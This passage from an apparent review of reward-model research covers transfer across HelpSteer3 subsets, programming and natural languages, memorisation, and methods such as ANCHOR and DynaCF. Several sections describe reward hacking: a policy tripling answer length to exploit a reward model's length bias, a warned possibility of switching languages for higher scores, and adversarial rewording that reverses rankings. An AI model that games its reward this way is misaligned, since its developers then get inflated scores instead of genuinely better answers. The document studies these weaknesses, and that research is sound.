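The model trained only on code got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs right, the lowest score of the nine. The model trained only on STEM questions got 66.7%, even though annotators of that subset had to skip tasks that required writing code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the criterion changed, because their annotators judged comments and style as well as correctness, while both tests count only correctness. The correct programs in RM-Bench often lack comments, as contest solutions tend to. A reward model that had learned to prefer well-commented code would gain nothing from that preference on the tests, and would lose points whenever the wrong program had better comments.

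The JudgeBench result alone is weak evidence because the two models differ by only five coding pairs out of about 42, a total suggested by the scores all being multiples of 1/42. Even if the models disagreed on only those five pairs, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 16. The STEM-only model also scores higher on RM-Bench's code questions, with 68.5% against 65.5% for the code-only model.

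The code-only model still had the highest score of the nine on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, at 74.0%, and the second-highest score overall. Wang and colleagues propose combining their code data with datasets that label only correctness, but they haven't tested this.

### Why multilingual data helped on an English test

RM-Bench's questions are in English, so familiarity with other languages can't explain the Multilingual model's lead. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to answer length. When both answers were short, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 84.6% for the English model and 84.7% for the Multilingual one. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the Multilingual one.

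The preference labels contain a matching difference. Annotators tended to choose the longer answer in every subset, but least so in the Multilingual one:

| Subset used alone | Extra length of chosen answers, on average | RM-Bench, easy split | RM-Bench, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 |

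The code-only model, whose training data had the largest length gap, scored highest of the four on the easy split but close to chance on the hard one, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. This fits the explanation about comments, since comments make code longer, but it would also fit a simple preference for long answers.

Chosen answers in the Multilingual subset had, on average, over three times as many headings as rejected ones, the largest difference in any subset, yet the Multilingual model was less influenced by formatting. Adding formatting to the wrong answer in a pair of long ones lowered its score by 4.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the English model. Headings were rare in all the subsets, so a few answers may be responsible for the Multilingual heading average.

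The Multilingual subset also differed from the General one in its annotation company, the strength of its preferences and the source of its prompts, any of which could have affected what the model learned. Wang and colleagues didn't train on a version of the General subset in which the chosen and rejected answers were equally long, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from length.

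### Generative models lose less from mixing

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with generative reward models:

| Training data | Scalar, RM-Bench | Generative, RM-Bench | Scalar, JudgeBench | Generative, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General + STEM + Code | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

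They conclude that generative models adapt better to subsets with different preferences. The JudgeBench scores support this, though the full mixture leads the English data by only about six pairs. On RM-Bench the full mixture gave no gain, and the Multilingual subset alone again scored highest. So the generative models avoided most of the loss from mixing but benefited from it only on JudgeBench.

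Writing out a judgement may not be the only reason the generative models did better. They started from a 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason step by step. When Wang and colleagues trained a generative model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the full dataset, it scored only 72.5 on RM-Bench and 53.4 on JudgeBench. The generative models also received written scoring guidelines and compared both answers directly, whereas the scalar models scored each answer separately.

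### What the mixtures do to a policy

Wang and colleagues then used three scalar reward models to train copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by reinforcement learning. The reward models were the English and Multilingual ones above and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an older NVIDIA model. Each copy wrote four answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other three.

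| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score | Average answer length on Arena Hard (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 3,558 |

Arena Hard consists of 500 difficult user requests, and a language model judges the answers. Of the three reward models, the one with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement on Arena Hard. The one with the best JudgeBench score produced the largest, but the JudgeBench scores put the other two in the wrong order. The policies ranked in the same order on MT Bench and WildBench, two other tests of chat ability, as on Arena Hard.

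Training with the English reward model made the policy's answers more than three times as long. The answers annotators preferred were only 9 to 19% longer on average, so reinforcement learning amplified a mild preference far beyond what the data showed. In one example, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The policy trained with the English model adds an introduction to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing, while the one trained with the Multilingual model gives only the tune and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that the longer reply could help a beginner, but acknowledge that its value depends on what the user already knows.

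Some of the English model's success on Arena Hard may be due to the judge's bias towards long answers. But length can't explain all of it, because the older reward model raised the score by 18 points while making answers only 18% longer.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because Wang and colleagues trained each policy on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset. They trained the Multilingual model's policy on prompts in other languages, then tested it mostly on English requests. They also trained it for 90 steps, compared with 430 for the English model's policy, whose learning rate they had lowered after an earlier run collapsed at about step 140. The number of steps doesn't explain why the older reward model did better than the Multilingual one, since its policy trained for only 100 steps at the same learning rate as the Multilingual model's, but the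 language of the prompts might. Training all three policies on the same prompts would settle this.

### Transfer between programming languages

For programming languages there is a more controlled experiment. Paul and colleagues trained four versions of their 8-billion-parameter Themis model on 50,000 code pairs each, changing only which languages the pairs came from. The table also includes Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B for comparison. Figures are accuracy on the Themis test in percent:

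| Training data | Python | JavaScript | Java | C | C++ | C# | Go | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| High-resource languages | 85.3 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| Java only | 81.4 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Python only | 86.0 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
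| Skywork (general preferences) | 77.7 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

High-resource languages are those with a lot of code available for training. The eighth language in the test is Ruby.

Training a reward model on 50,000 Python pairs, rather than 50,000 pairs spread over eight programming languages, raised its accuracy on Python by less than a point and lowered it by 10 to 15 points on Java, C, C++, C# and Go. Overall accuracy was 6.7 points higher with the mixed pairs, and increasing their number to the full 354,000 added another 4.5 points.

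Paul and colleagues found that training on Python transfers better to other dynamically typed languages, and training on Java to other statically typed ones. Statically typed languages, such as Java, C and Go, fix the type of each variable before the program runs, while dynamically typed ones, such as Python, JavaScript and Ruby, let it change as the program runs. The pattern is clear for the Python-only model, which scored within a point of the all-language model on JavaScript and at least 84% on Ruby, but fell behind Skywork on all five statically typed languages.

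Java training transferred more evenly. The Java-only model stayed within five points of the all-language model on Python, JavaScript, C, C++ and C#. Its weakest language was Go, which is statically typed like Java, so the type system alone doesn't predict how well training transfers.

Paul and colleagues also describe the differences between languages as small for all four models. That's true of the all-language model, whose scores span about 5 points, but the Python-only model's scores span more than 16. The researchers suggest that transfer works because the starting models had already been trained on a lot of code in many languages, and that training on many kinds of situation in a common language helps more than adding pairs in a rare one. The second suggestion fits the results for the high-resource mixture, which came within half a point of the all-language one overall, though it was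 four points worse on Go.

Some of what looks like a language effect may come from the test's mix of criteria, which differs between languages. Paul and colleagues don't report whether the four training sets had the same mix of criteria. If the Python set contained fewer efficiency pairs, for example, a model trained on it would do worse on C++ simply because nearly a third of the C++ test pairs are about efficiency.

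### Transfer between natural languages

Early work suggested that reward models trained in one language can work in others. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) argues that a model able to judge quality in one language should be able to do so in another, provided its initial training covered both. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports that, on a multilingual version of RewardBench, reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average than models trained on the language being tested.

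How well a reward model transfers to new languages depends on the subject. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), researchers trained reward models on English forum preferences and tested them on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Accuracy ranged from 57 to 68%. On simple explanations, the models beat an untrained baseline by 9 to 17 points. On legal advice and science questions, the gains were 0 to 6 points, some too small to distinguish from noise.

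More recent work tests whether adding other languages helps. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with their earlier R3 models, which had only English data. These are the results for models built on Qwen3-8B:

| Model | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
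| Qwen3-8B, without reward training | 86.6 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| R3, English data | 85.9 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| mR3, 72 languages | 88.4 | 84.8 | 90.5 |

Training on R3's English data made the model slightly worse on the multilingual tests. Training on mR3's multilingual data improved it on all three tests, including the English one. But R3 had only 14,000 examples, and mR3 also filtered out easy examples, so the extra languages aren't the only possible cause of the difference.

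Anugraha and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's English and multilingual generative reward models. The multilingual model scored 0.8 points higher on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, 0.9 higher on the English RewardBench, and 1.2 lower on an Indonesian test. Since the gain was as large in English as elsewhere, it probably has little to do with handling more languages. It is also unclear what data the multilingual model was trained on. Anugraha and colleagues say it was trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference, while Wang and colleagues say they trained theirs on the Multilingual subset.

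These tests all measure pairwise accuracy, which can hide a problem with the scores themselves. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The models gave higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81, and English had the lowest scores.

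On safety questions, one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same cut-off score for both languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The model scored one English answer that accepted a loaded claim about free speech at −4.51, and the same answer in Ukrainian at 3.57.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent a reward model from giving one language a constant bonus, because it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The bonus cancels out when a training algorithm compares several answers to one prompt, as long as they are all in the same language. It matters when a developer filters answers in many languages by a fixed score, or when a policy can choose its language. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might then learn to switch languages for a higher reward, though they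 didn't train one to test this.

They found that models tend to give higher scores to text that is less predictable to them, but predictability explains only part of the difference between languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also reports inconsistent scores across prompt languages. A Skywork model built on Qwen3 was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The researchers suspect that the cause is the mix of languages in the starting models' original training data.

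A study of a related kind of model supports the idea that the starting model matters. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice query. Every model was more accurate in English than in any of the 13 other languages. The gap between English and Tamil averaged 15.4 points for models built on Qwen3.8 and 4.0 points for those built on Gemma 4. In 81 further training runs, skills learned from English data carried over to other languages. A few thousand examples in the target language narrowed the large gaps, but more data didn't close them.

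Du and colleagues also found that the translator affects the measured gap between English and other languages. On the same reading comprehension questions, the models scored 98.8% in English, 94.1% in human translations and 97.7% in translations by a language model. If the same is true of reward models, developers who use a language model to translate an English preference test will underestimate how much accuracy their reward model loses in other languages.

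## Which habits of a dataset fail on other data, and what reduces them?

Reward models lose accuracy on new data when they have learned patterns that hold only in their training dataset. Some of these patterns are broad, such as a preference for long and compliant answers. Others are tied to details such as which language model wrote an answer or when an annotator joined the project. Several training methods reduce this drop in accuracy, usually by a few points, but none eliminates it.

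### What reward models memorise

High accuracy on a training pair can come from a general rule or from having seen that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguished the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For a single pair, it is the difference between two averages:

memorisation = P(chosen answer wins), averaged over models trained on the pair − P(chosen answer wins), averaged over models not trained on it

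If the first average is 0.90 and the second is 0.85, memorisation is only 0.05, so general patterns are almost enough to rank the pair correctly. If the second average is instead 0.30, memorisation is 0.60, and the models rank the pair correctly only because they have seen it.

Both averages require many models, so the researchers drew 25 subsets each from PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, and trained a reward model on each subset. Every pair is in 20 of its dataset's subsets and missing from the other five. Each subset includes either all of a person's pairs or none of them, so a model can't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a pair it wasn't trained on.

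Training started from Llama 3.2 1B and made three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after the first. The models therefore probably memorised more than a normally trained reward model would.

To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal. They fitted a small network to predict memorisation from the differences between the two answers and from information about the people and models involved. The network explained 39% of the variance in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

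One strong predictor was how clearly people preferred the chosen answer. The models were more confident about pairs with a clear preference after training on them, but hardly more confident about such pairs when they hadn't seen them. Ideally, models would apply general rules to the clear cases and memorise only the close ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the score gap on clear pairs is a safe way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss. In PRISM, the effect may come partly from the training loss, which included the difference between the user's two ratings. But it also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

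In PRISM, the strongest predictor of people's preferences was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models learned which language models' styles people usually liked and applied this to unseen pairs. They did especially badly on unseen pairs where people had preferred the answer from a usually unpopular model, and much better on such pairs after training on them. This shortcut is useless in reinforcement learning, where one policy writes all the answers.

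One language model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the reward models couldn't use that shortcut. On this dataset, they did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people were similar to the others in English proficiency and choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised something about this group. Since education and recruitment wave almost coincide, we can't tell from the data which of the two mattered.

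The reward models also applied simple rules too widely. They needed little memorisation for pairs in which people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but a lot when people preferred the shorter one. Similarly, they generalised easily to preferring answers that complied with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. In PRISM, the chosen answers in the most memorised pairs were often brief, sometimes a single word. Memorising these exceptions raises accuracy on the training data but doesn't help with new answers, because the models still apply the simple rule to them.

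These results are associations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was held out only five times. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and found the same main predictors. The larger model memorised slightly more and was not much better on unseen pairs. Neither experiment shows what happens in models with tens of billions of parameters.

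### Moving from one dataset to another

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of transfer between whole datasets in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each reward model on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Arena votes, then tested it on the other two datasets and on Nectar, WebGPT and a collection of summaries. Average accuracy fell on the unfamiliar datasets for all three starting models, which had 2 or 7 billion parameters.

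The main subject of the study was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a score for any answer:

implied score = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

where β is a constant. On held-back pairs from the training dataset, the implied scores were about as good as those of an ordinary reward model, which was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 95% of comparisons, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Two models can therefore look equally good on their own dataset and still differ in how well they transfer.

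The difference also affected policies trained on the scores. Lin and colleagues trained a policy for two further rounds on new prompts, once with each kind of score. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implied scores.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested transfer between datasets that are supposed to measure the same thing. The helpfulness datasets were HelpSteer3-Preference, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all three in the same category.

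The experiments use weak-to-strong training, which imitates a situation where people can't reliably judge a more capable model's answers. A small model, with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, learns from the true labels of half the training data and then labels the other half. An 8-billion-parameter model, the student, learns only from the small model's labels.

On average, the students were 1.0 point less accurate on their own dataset, and 6.4 points less accurate on the others, than 8-billion-parameter models trained on the true labels of the dataset being tested. The small model's imperfect labels account for about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 come from the change of dataset, because they remain when the 8-billion-parameter model learns from the source dataset's true labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and annotation rules, and the experiment doesn't show how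 much each difference contributes.

### Staying close to the starting model

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the model's internal representations away from generally useful features and towards features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises this movement. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and compare its final-layer states with the student's at each token of the answer. For an answer of T tokens, with states h₁ to h_T that each contain n numbers, the distance is

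D = (1 / (T × n)) × Σ ‖h_t(student) − h_t(frozen)‖²

and the loss for a pair of answers is

loss = preference loss + λ × (D for one answer + D for the other)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The frozen copy is necessary only during training, which takes about 14% longer. The next table shows results for a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, measured in percentage points gained over its small teacher:

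| Training method | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful part | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Stopping early also helped, which fits the idea that a model gradually loses something useful as it trains on one dataset. But the evidence for this drift is indirect. The weakest of the three penalty strengths Le and colleagues tried worked best, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that drift is the only cause of the failures.

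ANCHOR doesn't always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3-Preference was 2.6 points less accurate than its small teacher on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, and changing the penalty's strength or layer didn't fix this. Across all the experiments, ANCHOR reduced the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5, which put the students within 0.2 points of models trained on the source dataset's true labels. ANCHOR therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to weak labels, but the students were still far behind models trained on true labels for the dataset being tested.

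Paul and colleagues use a different method to preserve what the starting model knows. The loss for the Themis models has three terms. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, y₁ is the chosen answer, x is the request and c is the optional criterion prompt, then

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂) − λ log P(y₁ | c, x) + μ(s₁ + s₂)²

where σ is the logistic function, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

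- **Preference.** The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
- **Language modelling.** The second term falls as the network gets better at predicting the chosen answer token by token. The network therefore has to retain what it needs to write good code, and can't use its internal states only for whatever separates the training pairs.
- **Score size.** The third term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the same preference loss as 0.75 and −0.75, but the first two incur a penalty of 6.25μ and the other two incur none. This fixes the midpoint of each pair, which Bradley-Terry training leaves open.

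The formula printed in Themis gives the third term the opposite sign, which would reward large sums, but Paul and colleagues describe it as a way to limit the size of the scores. They tested the 8-billion-parameter model without the two extra terms, and then also without the first training stage on general preferences:

| Version | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security | All pairs |
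|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Without the extra terms | 89.4 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Without the extra terms or the general stage | 86.4 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 85.1 |

The two extra terms helped on every criterion, most of all on readability. Paul and colleagues removed both terms at once, so the results don't show which one matters more. The test also resembles the training data, so a gain of 2.6 points on it is only weak evidence of better transfer to other data.

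Training on ratings as well as preference pairs, as some multi-score models do, may also help the network retain useful information.

### Does the score depend on the prompt?

A reward model can rank most training pairs correctly without using the prompt, because each pair of answers usually appears under only one prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested for this in the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with others chosen at random. The gaps between the scores of paired answers stayed centred on their original values, so the model could favour one answer over another by a similar amount even when the prompt had nothing to do with either.

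They split the score gap between two answers into a part that depends on the prompt and a part, b, that doesn't. To find b, they look for the number that leaves the model undecided on average once they subtract it:

average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − b) = ½

Suppose three prompts are equally likely and the gaps are 3, 2 and 1. Then b is 2, because the logistic values of 1, 0 and −1 average one half. The first prompt accounts for only 1 of the 3 points in its gap. The full method weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced both answers.

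A simple average of the scores would be easier to calculate, but a few extreme values could dominate it. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one answer scores a million points higher than another under 0.1% of prompts and one point lower under the other 99.9%. Its average score is still about 1,000 points higher.

The training method uses b to decide which pairs to learn from. A large positive b means the model would favour the chosen answer under most prompts, so more training on the pair could strengthen a bias. A negative b means the pair contradicts the model's current bias. At each step, the method trains on the pairs with small or negative b and puts the others back for later. It therefore gives more weight to pairs like the exceptions that separated correctness from length in the small algebraic model.

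Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. But on trick questions it rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still well below the accuracy expected from guessing.

They also trained larger models on 300,000 pairs from an ordinary preference mixture. RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a model built on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificially combined prompts and answers to the training data, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral. Reward models trained on forum preferences also chose better answers in best-of-32 sampling, raising the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat ability, from 35.8% to 44.7%.

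However, some preferences that ignore the prompt are valid. A false statement or a security hole, for example, makes an answer worse under almost any prompt. A model that has learned to detect such errors will have a large b for pairs where one answer contains them, so the method will postpone these pairs along with those that differ only in length. Returning the postponed pairs to the pool for later limits the harm.

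### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for shortcuts by changing an answer's style and checking how its score responds. Before training, fixed rules produce versions of each chosen answer with different formatting, wording or tone but the same main content. During training, the method compares the score gap for the original pair with the gap when one of these versions replaces the chosen answer:

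sensitivity = average change in the gap + k × share of versions that score below the rejected answer

weight = 1 − sensitivity, but at least 0.1

Here k is a constant, and the weight multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the original gap is 1.5, and two altered versions reduce it to 1.3 and 1.0. The changes average 0.35 and neither version reverses the ranking, so the pair's weight is 0.65. If both versions instead reduced the gap to −0.2, the weight would be 0.1. The altered answers are used only to measure sensitivity, not as training pairs.

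Liu and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3-Preference with and without this weighting:

| Model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |

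Most of the gain is on the hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. But the larger model is 36 points less accurate there than on the easy split, so style still strongly affects its scores. The choice of data may matter more than the weighting, because in NVIDIA's experiments with a larger model, accuracy on the hard split varied far more between subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference.

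The weights have to change as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on the hard split, below the 41.3% from ordinary training. At that stage the model hasn't learned to score answers, so its sensitivity is a weak indicator of which shortcuts it will pick up. Searching for suspicious pairs once is therefore a poor substitute for checking during training.

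### How often rewording reverses a judgement

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures how easily small changes in wording can reverse a correct ranking. For each pair that a reward model ranked correctly, the researchers found the five positions in each answer where a change would affect the score most. GPT-4o then reworded the text there without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking reversed. In a separate test, they added a warning to the better answer (for example, that it might be misleading) and an endorsement to the worse one.

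Each figure is the percentage of initially correct rankings that the changes reversed. The HH-RLHF pairs concern harmlessness, and the TruthfulQA pairs compare true and false answers to factual questions.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, reworded | HH-RLHF, phrases added | TruthfulQA, reworded | TruthfulQA, phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 36.0 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
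| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 33.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 99.4 |

These are worst-case rates, because the procedure searches for wording that reverses the ranking. A random paraphrase would presumably reverse it much less often. The models' accuracy was also low to begin with. They ranked only 53 to 64% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 14 to 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, so many of their correct rankings may have depended on small differences in score. The added phrases are a less convincing test, since a warning that an answer is unreliable arguably does make it worse. But the worst case matters in reinforcement learning, because training also pushes the policy towards whatever wording scores highest.

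The researchers then tried to detect and correct these reversals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the larger Skywork model on HH-RLHF, a classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the same kind of classifier using the raw internal states.

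Correcting the scores was harder. A learned correction based on the same features restored the right ranking in 81.3% of pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of reworded pairs. The correction for rewording also reversed the rankings of about 6% of unaltered pairs, all of which had been ranked correctly.

### Do broader criteria make a model more robust?

Training on several criteria might make shortcuts less useful, because a feature that correlates with correct code won't necessarily correlate with fast or secure code. Paul and colleagues tested the Themis models on Aletheia-Adv, a set of correct and incorrect programs altered in ways that tend to mislead automatic judges. The table gives average accuracy across C++, Java and Python, and scores on the Themis test. CodeScaler is a family of reward models specialised in correctness, and Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on general preferences.

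| Parameters | Themis, own test | Themis, altered pairs | CodeScaler, altered pairs | Skywork, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 79.3 | 52.1 | – | 44.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.0 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| 4 billion | 88.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.0 |
| 8 billion | 89.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 57.1 |
| 14 billion | 91.2 | 77.8 | – | – |
| 32 billion | 91.8 | 82.2 | – | – |

The smallest Themis model does well on its own test but barely better than guessing on the altered pairs. The largest model, trained on the same data, scores 30 points higher on these pairs, so robustness here depends heavily on model size.

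Training on broader criteria doesn't seem to add protection, since CodeScaler is as accurate as Themis at 8 billion parameters and about 2 points more accurate at the two smaller sizes. Training on code seems to help, since both families are much more accurate than Skywork. AceCodeRM-32B, which learned from test results, scores 64.2% on these pairs, which is also higher than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

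Paul and colleagues also had reward models rank 40 solutions by language models to each of a set of programming contest problems. Their rankings' correlation with the test results was about 0.44 for both Themis and CodeScaler at 8 billion parameters, and 0.50 to 0.54 for the largest Themis model. For Athene-RM-70B, it was close to zero in C++ and Java and 0.13 in Python. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's correlations were 0.37 to 0.39, although it had done slightly worse than Athene on the Themis test. Accuracy on pairs of mostly human-written programs therefore poorly predicted how well these models ranked programs written by language models.

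Both experiments measure only correctness, which favours models specialised in it, like CodeScaler. On the Themis test, the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler model scored 61.3% on execution efficiency and 73.3% on security, compared with 83.7% and 93.3% for Themis. At that size, the extra criteria let Themis judge more qualities of code without making it less robust on correctness. Researchers could test whether the extra criteria also protect against shortcuts by running the correctness-only version of Themis on the same altered pairs, and by creating altered pairs for the other four criteria.
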